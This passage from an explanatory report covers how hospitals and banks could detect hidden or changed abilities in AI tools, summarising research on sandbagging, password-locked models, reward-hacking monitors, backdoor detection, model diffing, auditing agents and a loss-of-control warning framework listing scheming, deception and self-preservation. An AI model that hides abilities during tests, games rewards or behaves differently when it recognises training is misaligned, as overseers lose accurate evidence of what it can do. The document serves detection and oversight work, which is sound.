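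These measurements take almost no effort to collect but raise many false alarms. If the bank checks length, delay and cost every day, and ordinary variation pushes each one past its threshold on 1% of days, it should expect 3 × 365 × 0.01 ≈ 11 false alarms a year. Requiring a shift to last a week would remove most of them, because a busy afternoon slows responses only briefly, while a change in speed caused by a new model persists.

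Requests for tools or data are a more specific sign. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, lists unusual calls to other software, unexpected network connections, odd permission requests and attempts to copy data out. A bank's complaint sorter has no obvious reason to ask for access to customer accounts. If it did, the bank would first have to rule out a new feature, a staff mistake or an instruction hidden in a customer's letter. This sign is useful only for tools that can make requests. In a stroke detector, the software around the model makes any connections, so an unexpected one would more likely mean a bug or an intruder.

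Mentions of testing are hard to use as a sign in a hospital, because notes there are full of tests and evaluations. A more useful search would look for remarks about the tool's own situation, such as a comment that a patient seems invented. The sorter can't make such remarks in its output. They might appear in the model's written reasoning, but the supplier may not share it, and newer models can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down.

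A gap between tests and service is the most direct evidence that test results are misleading, but measuring it takes many confirmed cases. Take the earlier example of a triage tool that misses 5% of strokes in its tests and 12% in routine care. With 200 strokes in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/200) ≈ 0.028,

so the gap of 0.07 is about 2.5 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. With only 50 strokes in each group, it would be about 1.3 standard errors and easy to dismiss. Even a clear gap may have a dull explanation, such as older patients or blurrier scans in routine care.

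### Why a failed probe proves little

Elicitation is a deliberate attempt to bring out a model's full capabilities, including latent ones. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well on representative inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that supply the ability. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not.

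One good answer can therefore go a long way towards showing that an ability is present, while no number of bad answers quite shows that it is absent, since the right prompt may be one that nobody has tried. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that its tool can translate, and that a single probe would reveal this 30% of the time if it could. After one failed probe, the chance that the tool can translate is still

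0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%.

Ten failed probes would reduce the probability that the tool has the capability to about 3%, but only if each probe had an independent chance of success. If one filter blocks every translation request, the last nine failures add no evidence, and the probability stays at the 41% reached after the first. Varying the type of probe is better than repeating the same one, and testing without the filter is better still.

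A model's wrong answers can sometimes reveal that it is hiding an ability. Psychologists check whether a patient is faking memory loss by asking questions with two options. Somebody who remembers nothing should get about half right and has only about a 0.2% chance of scoring 35 or lower out of 100, so a patient who scores that badly probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models instructed to do badly. The test didn't work well, because the models tended to favour a particular answer position instead of avoiding the correct answer. A sudden preference for option A may therefore be worth investigating, though models can have such preferences for innocent reasons.

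### Experiments with hidden abilities

Researchers can measure how well elicitation works by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and asking others to find it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover that performance without the password on tasks that included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

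Further training worked well when good examples were available. For tasks with long written answers, one correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem could also recover hidden performance on others. But poor demonstrations gave poor results however many there were, and when the task was to explain mistakes in code, even good demonstrations left performance well below its full level. The need for good demonstrations is a problem for anyone testing for an ability that exceeds their own, because they can't write them.

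*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during an evaluation, and three that were harmless but behaved oddly. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which were which, using transcripts, prompts and some internal measurements. It classified one of the five correctly and wrongly classified all three harmless models as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from random guessing.

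The training was more successful than that score suggests. A single correct demonstration restored full performance in every model with a hidden ability. It also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had a hidden ability. Hospitals and banks would face the same ambiguity, since a demonstration may only show the model what format to use. They could reduce the problem by giving the same demonstration to a model known to lack the ability, as the X-ray studies did with untrained networks.

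These results may be too pessimistic about ordinary narrow tools, because the team that prepared the models was trying to fool the testers, and most suppliers have no reason to hide that a complaint sorter can write poems. Taylor and colleagues also warn that ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of testers are too few to estimate error rates. Still, the testers were specialists, and they did much worse from prompts and transcripts than a typical buyer would probably expect.

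Later work deals with the shortage of good demonstrations. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 conference paper, found that supervisors weaker than the model could recover its hidden performance if they combined training on examples with training by reward. Neither method was reliable alone. According to a summary published by MATS, a research fellowship programme, the model must also be unable to tell training from deployment. Otherwise it can perform well during training and underperform again afterwards. Evaluation awareness could therefore undermine the best elicitation method as well as ordinary tests.

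### Has the supplier changed the model?

A hospital that has probed its tool thoroughly needs to know when those results are out of date. If the tool calls a supplier's model over a network, the hospital can't inspect the model's parameters, but it can compare the tool's current answers with a stored sample of earlier ones.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. The tester sends the same prompts to two versions of a service, such as the service in January and the service now. For each pair of answers to one prompt, *k* counts how many positions contain the same token. If *a* and *a′* are two old answers and *b* and *b′* two new ones, the distance between the versions is

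*D* = E[*k*(*a*, *a′*)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b′*)] − 2E[*k*(*a*, *b*)],

where E means the average. Suppose two old answers typically agree in 12 positions, and so do two new ones. If an old and a new answer also agree in 12, *D* is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree in only 9, *D* is 6. To find out whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the old and new answers together, split them at random and recalculate *D*.

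The test detected several kinds of change at a median rate of 77.4%, using 250 answers from each version (ten to each of 25 prompts). It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code when the prompts came from Wikipedia, so the tester doesn't need to guess what the change was about. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per service, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the version Meta had released.

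Later tests need far fewer tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a single letter, "x", and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its possible first tokens. In laboratory tests with ten samples from each version, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, although changes made with small adapters were harder to find. The team then checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Two suppliers replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply. The main limitation is that only 23% of the services the team could reach on one large marketplace returned these probabilities.

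*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that limitation by searching for prompts on which a model's two most likely first words are almost tied. At the least random setting, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to its parameters tends to break the tie, so that only one of the words appears. The team recorded 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then sent each prompt three times a day. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes in eight of 53 services. One supplier's public log confirmed that requests for a model with seven billion parameters now went to a different model with 14 billion. Any tool built on that service would have received a new base model under the old name.

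A bank could adapt this idea to its complaint sorter if the sorter's answers vary. Suppose it finds five letters that the tool files under fees half the time and under fraud the other half. Sending each letter three times should usually produce a mixture. The chance of three identical answers is 1/4 for one letter and (1/4)⁵, about one in 1,000, for all five. If each letter gets the same category all three times, something has almost certainly changed. A hospital with a locked image classifier doesn't need this method, because it can resend stored scans and compare the scores directly.

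Suppliers may also change the model for only some requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues mention faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of one model's requests at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for such partial changes. The test uses a copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely each answer is, adjusts for ordinary differences in settings, and counts the answers that remain very unlikely. With 200 requests, it detected a change affecting 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. Two older tests adapted for comparison, including the one by Gao and colleagues, never detected a change of that size.

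| Test | Requests per check | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole answers (Gao and colleagues) | 250 | A stored sample of the same size |
| Comparing probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | 10 in the laboratory, 24 in the field | A service that reveals probabilities |
| Near-tied prompts (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | 15 | Prompts with near ties, found for 78% of 131 services |
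| Finding partial changes (*API-TAIL*) | 200 | A copy of the advertised model |

*API-TAIL* had the most difficulty detecting a substitute when it was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, it never detected a 10% mixture of that release. This matters because replacing one release with the next is probably the most common kind of update, and the two can differ in ability more than their everyday prose suggests.

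Frequent checks also raise false alarms. Gao and colleagues set their test's false-alarm rate at 5%, so a hospital that ran it every week would expect 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year. At the rate of 0.86 changes a year, most of its alarms would be false. If the hospital repeated the test after each alarm and acted only when the second run also raised an alarm, it would expect 0.13 false alarms a year, provided the runs were independent. Repeating the test would also lower the chance of confirming a real change in a given week from about 77% to 60%, though the hospital could still detect a lasting change the following week.

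A new graphics chip, a small safety fix or a far more capable model can trigger these tests, so the hospital can best use them to decide when to repeat its out-of-scope probes.

### How often users would report a rare behaviour

Suppose a tool does something outside its purpose once in 10,000 outputs, and a hospital uses it 100,000 times a year. The behaviour appears about ten times a year. If users recognise a tenth of those cases as strange and report a twentieth of the ones they recognise, the expected number of reports is

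100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 0.05 a year,

or one every 20 years. The rates of recognition and reporting are assumptions, but even if users reported every case they recognised, there would be only one report a year. A manager who received it could easily put it down to a typing mistake.

Reviewers are also unlikely to find a rare behaviour by reading a random sample. If it occurs in 1 of every 10,000 outputs, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one case is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%. For a 95% chance, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 outputs, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. The number needed is roughly 3/*p*, where *p* is how often the behaviour occurs, so a behaviour ten times rarer needs ten times as much reading.

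Software could screen all of a tool's outputs. Suppose the tool produces about 100,000 outputs a year, ten of them strange, and an automated reviewer correctly flags 90% of the strange ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a year it would flag nine real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. A person could still check every flag in about 34 hours, at two minutes each. The bigger danger is that someone who has dismissed 200 false flags in a row will also dismiss the real one. Inserting a few known cases and measuring how many the person catches would help.

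Sharing evidence between hospitals would help too. A single hospital would expect one report every 20 years, but 20 hospitals with the same tool would together expect one a year. Kellogg and colleagues propose a shared monitoring system that would require hospitals to record their use of language models in a standard way, but not to exchange patient data or models. Somebody would also need to notice that three differently worded complaints describe the same thing.

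These signs help only if the behaviour appears in ordinary use. If nobody asks the discharge summariser to write code, only a probe will reveal that it can.

### Borrowing a method from intelligence agencies

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies listed events that might precede an attack, such as troop movements, and then looked for evidence of them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose using this method, called indications and warning, for AI systems that might escape human control. They list seven indicators to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour.

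The proposal also has warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, people have seen indications only in research. Isolated incidents in real use can raise the level to 2, and consistent patterns across several deployments can raise it to 3. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, people have lost effective control.

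A hospital or bank benefits most from deciding beforehand what would count as a warning and who would respond. Without a plan, the IT department may see an odd connection, a nurse an odd answer and the finance office a higher bill, and none of them will tell the others. A one-page plan could require a new round of probes whenever any two of these signs appear within a month.

The seven indicators are a poor fit for narrow tools. They mostly describe a system that works against the people in charge of it, and none of them is broader competence alone. A stroke detector that responds to tumours, for example, isn't resisting anyone. The report covers only general-purpose systems, mainly language models and agents built on them, so it wasn't meant for image classifiers or credit scores.

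Counting signs can also exaggerate the evidence when they share a cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any month that a supplier has replaced the model, and that longer delays and longer answers are each ten times as likely if it has. If the two signs are independent, seeing both raises the chance to about 50%. If a new software setting makes the answers longer, and longer answers always cause longer delays, the delays add no evidence and the chance is only about 9%. A warning system that only counts signs would score both cases the same.

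Tkeshelashvili and colleagues based the proposal on expert meetings, interviews, tabletop exercises and published incidents. They acknowledge that future systems may fail in ways nobody has listed, and that a system may already be in wide use by the time a serious warning appears. Nobody seems to have measured how often the method would miss real problems or raise false alarms. The method is a sensible way to organise evidence, but its warning levels should not be read as probabilities.

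### Which signals suit which tool

The table ranks the signals roughly by usefulness relative to cost across the four kinds of narrow tool. It also includes comparing a tool's current answers with stored ones, which reveals changes in the model. The ratings are judgements, because no study has tested all of these signals on the same tools.

| Signal | Cost | Small statistical score | Single-task network | Fine-tuned general model | General model called over a network |
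|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with stored answers | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Out-of-scope probes | Low for text, moderate for images | None | Medium | High | High |
| Removed input | Low | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Unneeded requests | Low | None | None | High if it has connections | High if it has connections |
| Tests compared with service | High | Medium | High | High | High |
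| Tasks missing from training data | Moderate | None | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Length, delay and computing use | Very low | None | Low | Low | Medium |
| Mentions of testing | Moderate | None | None | Low | Medium |

For a scoring model with only a few weights, reading the weights is better than any behavioural test, and rescoring stored applications is enough to show whether the vendor has changed them. For a neural network that checks scans for stroke, the testing budget is best spent on blacked-out scans and confirmed diagnoses, because unexpected behaviour is likely to come from a shortcut rather than a general skill.

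If the tool is a fine-tuned general model, its maker should run the probes, because the maker can switch off the filters and train the model further to elicit abilities, which a hospital using the tool usually can't do. If the tool calls a supplier's model, the buyer could run a small comparison test every night, and 50 varied probes whenever that test raises a confirmed alarm. At current prices, the requests would cost very little, and most of the expense would be the time of someone who knows what the tool could do the month before.

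## Can the extra capability be found inside the model?

The extra capability can sometimes be found inside the model. People with access to a model's internals can test whether it carries a particular kind of information, and they can often tell roughly what retraining changed. None of these methods produces a complete list of what a model can do, and most of the evidence comes from language models that researchers altered on purpose. Hospitals and banks also rarely have access to the internals of a tool they bought.

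### Probes

A probe is the kind of small classifier that researchers used to find the board in the Othello network. Suppose a bank wants to know whether the model in its complaint sorter can distinguish letters that auditors invented from letters that customers wrote. It collects 500 of each and runs them through the model. At a chosen layer, the model turns each letter into a list *h* of perhaps 4,096 numbers, called activations. The bank uses 800 of the letters to fit

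*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*),

where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability that the letter is invented. It then tests the probe on the other 200 letters.

The probe has to be tested on held-out letters. With 4,097 adjustable numbers, it can usually separate the 800 training letters perfectly however the bank labels them, so its score on those letters doesn't show whether it has learned a real pattern.

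If the probe gets 190 of the 200 right, the bank should still rule out some simpler explanations. A classifier that only counts words might do as well, which would mean that the invented letters differ in their wording. An untrained network might also do fairly well, as one did at recognising race in X-rays. Or the probe may recognise individual auditors, if their letters are in both the 800 and the 200. To check, the bank can give every writer a random label and train a second probe to predict it. If the second probe succeeds on the held-out letters, the bank should divide the letters again so that no writer appears in both sets.

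As with race in X-rays, even a probe that passes these checks doesn't show that the sorter uses the information. To test that, the bank can do what the Othello researchers did and shift the activations for an invented letter along *w* until the probe classifies it as real. If the sorter then often picks a different category, and equally large shifts in random directions don't have this effect, the sorter probably uses the information.

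The main weakness of probes is that somebody has to think of the ability and collect labelled examples of it. A probe for invented letters won't reveal that the model can write malware.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model, such as a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, to find what changed. The tester doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. But the method finds only differences, so it is much better at detecting capability drift than abilities the tool has always had. If the base model could write code and the fine-tuned one still can, there may be no difference to find.

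*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called MNEME, which runs about 200 million tokens of general text through both models and records their activations at one layer. The text can be unrelated to the fine-tuning, so the tester doesn't need the training data.

Single activations are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. MNEME therefore trains a crosscoder, a small network that describes both models' activations using one shared list of roughly 100,000 features. If the old model's activations for a token are *a* and the new model's are *a′*, the crosscoder learns

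*z* = TopK(encoder(*a*, *a′*)), with *a* ≈ *zD* and *a′* ≈ *zD′*.

TopK keeps about 100 features per token and sets the rest to zero, which encourages each feature to represent something specific. *D* and *D′* convert the features back into each model's activations. If a feature contributes much more to the new model's activations than to the old one's, fine-tuning has probably strengthened it. A language model then reads the passages that activate the feature most and describes what they have in common.

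Kassem and colleagues tested MNEME in three settings: removing knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, training on insecure code (which can cause emergent misalignment), and fine-tuning that weakens refusals. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to guess the side effects from the topic of the fine-tuning.

| Change to the model | Models | What MNEME had to identify | MNEME's accuracy | GPT-4o's guess |
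|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of weapons knowledge | Three, with 3 to 8 billion parameters | Subjects in which the model got worse | 92–98% | Much lower |
| Training on insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Subjects in which the model got worse | 92.2% | 46.2% |
| Training on insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Harmful features | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Training on ten examples of obedience | Llama 2 7B Chat | Harmful features | 82.2% | 37.1% |
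| Training on ordinary instructions | Llama 2 7B Chat | Harmful features | 92.9% | 94.1% |

These results are less impressive than they look. The paper's introduction gives different figures: 95% for removing knowledge, 85% for ordinary fine-tuning and 50% for emergent misalignment. In the insecure-code experiment, MNEME was 92.2% accurate but found only 63% of the subjects where performance had got worse.

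A bigger problem is that the three tests on harmful features can't provide a false-positive rate. In the insecure-code and obedience tests, MNEME's precision was perfect and its accuracy equalled the share of harmful cases it found. That can happen only if the tests contained no harmless cases, in which case a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The figures for ordinary instructions fit the same pattern.

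MNEME also hasn't been shown to detect new abilities, since the tests covered lost abilities and harmful behaviour. In principle, it could detect one in a hospital's note-tidying tool if an update strengthened features related to drug doses. But Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that general text may not reveal rare or specialised abilities, and that the automatic descriptions of features can be wrong.

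Crosscoders can also create apparent differences between models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a feature may look exclusive to one model partly because of how the crosscoder was trained. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents a version designed for narrow fine-tuning and reports no false positives. However, its comparison with other methods counts failures to find the planted change as false positives, while most people would call them misses.

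*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a stricter approach called stage-wise diffing. This method tries the new data on the old model, the old data on the new model, and the new data on the new model. Features that appear only in the last case probably come from fine-tuning. The method requires the training data, which a hospital may have for its own retraining but not for a vendor's.

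### Traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a much simpler comparison can reveal what a model was trained on. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a base model and its fine-tuned version, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

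*d* = average of (*h*′ − *h*),

where *h* comes from the base model and *h*′ from the fine-tuned one. They then translated *d* into words. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were related to the fine-tuning data, even though the text was not.

They also added a multiple of *d* to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, one model, trained on risky financial advice, promoted high-growth stocks.

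To measure how useful these traces are, the team gave them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out how 33 models had been fine-tuned. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and included some trained on false facts or bad medical advice. With the traces and up to five prompts to both versions of each model, the agent identified the broad aim in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to the internals did so in 39%. Since every model had a planted trait, the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would report a trait in a model that had none.

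The study also tested whether the models used the direction *d*, which an ordinary probe does not do. The researchers replaced the part of the activations along *d* with the base model's values. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their own training data, so they had been using the direction. Two of the three models tested did better on general text, which suggests that the traces are a form of overfitting.

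### Do laboratory models make it too easy?

If the traces come from overfitting to a very uniform dataset, they may be weaker in ordinary products. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated text removed most of them. With equal amounts of unrelated and fine-tuning text, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for identifying only the subject. The team also found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

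Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection systematically in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave two base models, each with about a billion parameters, harmless quirks such as a preference for Italian food, varying the training method but keeping the strength of the quirk roughly constant. One test used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. When the researchers built the quirk into a stage of the base model's original training, which is probably more realistic, the figure was 10.8%.

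Unrelated data had less consistent effects than in the earlier study. Across eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. So a method that works on one laboratory model may not work on a vendor's product. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar link between realism and ease of auditing in models trained on medical questions, though it doesn't show that one causes the other.

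A hospital tool fine-tuned only on discharge summaries might well have strong traces, but they would mostly show that it was trained on discharge summaries. The hospital would be more interested in a side effect of a few hundred unusual records in a large, varied dataset. That case is closer to the mixed-data experiments, so the trace could be faint.

Investigators who compare a model with its base model can also mistake the effects of harmless training for a hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared ways of finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They looked at differences in parameters, activations and outputs between versions of Qwen3.5-4B. For each backdoored model, they also trained a control on the same prompts with normal answers. Two apparent successes proved false because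 similar signals appeared in the controls. The best single method ranked a word related to the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, but the researchers knew which word to look for. Every method failed on some backdoor or attempt to hide one.

### Monitoring activations as a model answers

Unlike the methods so far, which examine a model before use or between updates, an activation monitor works while the model is answering. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built one for *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how answers are scored instead of doing the task properly, such as stuffing an essay with keywords that raise its score.

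The team fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. For each model, it trained one adapter on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. The monitor converts each token's activations into features, then uses a linear classifier, like the bank's probe, to estimate the probability of reward hacking. It averages these estimates across the answer's tokens and four layers, and raises an alarm if the average is at least 0.5.

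The researchers then tried the monitor on adapters it had never processed, whose training data contained between 5% and 90% reward hacking. They compared its alarms with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, using

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of alarms that were right and *R* the share of hacked answers that the monitor caught. Across the mixed and fully reward-hacking adapters, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. With ordinary adapters it was 1.00, meaning that the monitor and GPT-4o agreed completely. The study doesn't give a false-positive rate, and F1 can't supply one because it ignores answers that the monitor correctly left alone.

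The classifier learned to recognise which adapter had produced the activations, not which individual answers were hacked. It may partly detect the style of the fine-tuning data, much as a network trained to detect pneumonia can learn to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Its agreement with GPT-4o suggests that it also detects something more useful. A supplier could adapt the method to flag answers about drug doses in a note-tidying tool, but would first need examples of such answers.

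### Predicting side effects from the training data

It would be cheaper to find a problem before fine-tuning. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried to do this for the datasets in their subliminal-learning experiments. They ran each dataset through the base model before any fine-tuning and averaged the activations at the end of each example. They then added a multiple of this average, *s*, to the model's activations as it answered test questions:

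*a′* = *a* + α*s*.

For example, if the answers shift towards Ronald Reagan, fine-tuning on the data may cause the same shift. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

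The predictions were close for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York City. The team also tested Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 12B and reported that the method generally took about 20% as much computing time as fine-tuning.

The method may do worse in practice, because the researchers tried several values of α and reported the best result. A bank wouldn't know which value was best until after fine-tuning. The study also gives no false-positive rate. The bank would have to choose the test questions, so it would learn nothing about side effects it hadn't thought of.

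### Agents that audit fine-tuned models

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* by Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) has the clearest false-positive figures. Their agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on 13 fine-tuned GPT models, eight deliberately harmful and five benign, and audited each model 20 times with every set of tools.

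| What the agent could use | Harmful models caught at 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions and safety tests adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including data summaries and computer code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent did badly when it could only question the models, because several of them misbehaved only after a particular phrase or in a cipher. With access to the training data, it could see what to try. There were only 100 audits of benign models, 20 for each of five models, so a 1% false-positive rate means a single false alarm. Some of the high scores for benign models were also partly justified. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests.

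Combining audits caught many more harmful models. Using only training data and questions, a single agent caught 5.6% of them with no false alarms. When another agent reviewed ten such audits and investigated further, the figure rose to 49.4%.

Egler and colleagues asked about harm. A supplier could instead give a similar agent the tool's intended purpose and ask what else the model can do, though that use would need its own test.

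### Images, credit scores and sensors

Probes also work well on other neural networks, and much of the evidence on race in X-rays came from probes. A factory could use one to check whether a network that predicts pump failures has learned to recognise the night shift from vibration readings. The factory would need only recordings labelled by shift.

The methods that translate activations into words are harder to apply to image classifiers and sensor networks, which have no vocabulary. A radiologist could instead look at the scans that most strongly activate a changed feature. This seems feasible but would need testing on networks with known changes.

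Minder and colleagues tested three versions of an image-and-text model that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images. The traces were almost absent, probably because the training data was more varied. The agent could still sometimes identify the subject of the training, although it couldn't send the models any pictures. These models could write, so the result is weak evidence about a stroke detector that returns only an alert.

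Comparing activations directly also requires two closely related networks. If a maker retrains its stroke detector from random parameters, the new network may represent the same things in a different order, so subtracting one set of activations from the other would be meaningless. The maker could instead train the same kind of probe on each version to detect tumours. If the probe did much better on the new network's activations, the maker would have a reason to investigate.

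Many credit models consist of hundreds of decision trees, which have no layers of activations to probe. For those models, the bank would have to rescore stored applications instead and examine the applicants whose scores changed most.

### Who can look inside

Access depends mainly on who trained the model and where it runs.

| Who | What they can usually inspect | What that allows |
|---|---|---|
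| Hospital or bank with a vendor's finished tool | Inputs and outputs | Comparing answers |
| Hospital or bank that fine-tunes through a supplier's service | Its training data and the outputs of both versions | Auditing agents |
| Hospital or bank that fine-tunes an open model | Its training data and both versions' parameters | All the methods |
| Regulator | Documents and test results from the maker | Checking other people's work |
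| Base-model supplier | Its own model, plus customers' versions and data if they train on its servers | All the methods |

Buyers of finished tools can still run some checks by comparing two versions of a model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that using a language model to compare two versions' answers can work about as well as methods that analyse features. Both approaches found undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini, but neither detected that another model had learned to assume its user was female. If a service reveals the probabilities of possible next words, a buyer with access to the model before and after fine-tuning can also use *Diff Mining* (2026), which looks for words that fine-tuning has made more likely, even in unrelated text.

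The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets an outside assessor obtain a high-risk tool's trained model and parameters, but only on a reasoned request after other checks have proved insufficient. The FDA could receive a description of a base model through a confidential master file, but it couldn't run a probe from that description alone.

The supplier is therefore best placed to do this work for its customers. It could test its base model's abilities once and give every toolmaker the results. After each update, it could compare the old and new versions and tell customers which abilities had changed, without giving them the parameters. For customers who fine-tune on its servers, it could run an auditing agent before releasing the new version. It could also run an activation monitor and send the hospital a warning with any suspicious answer.

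Suppliers would be checking their own products, so customers need a way to test those checks. A hospital could fine-tune one copy of its discharge summariser to add a harmless behaviour, such as writing all numbers as words, and fine-tune another copy on the same records without adding that behaviour. If the hospital gave the supplier both copies to audit without saying which was which, it would learn whether the supplier could find a planted change and whether the supplier reported one that wasn't there.
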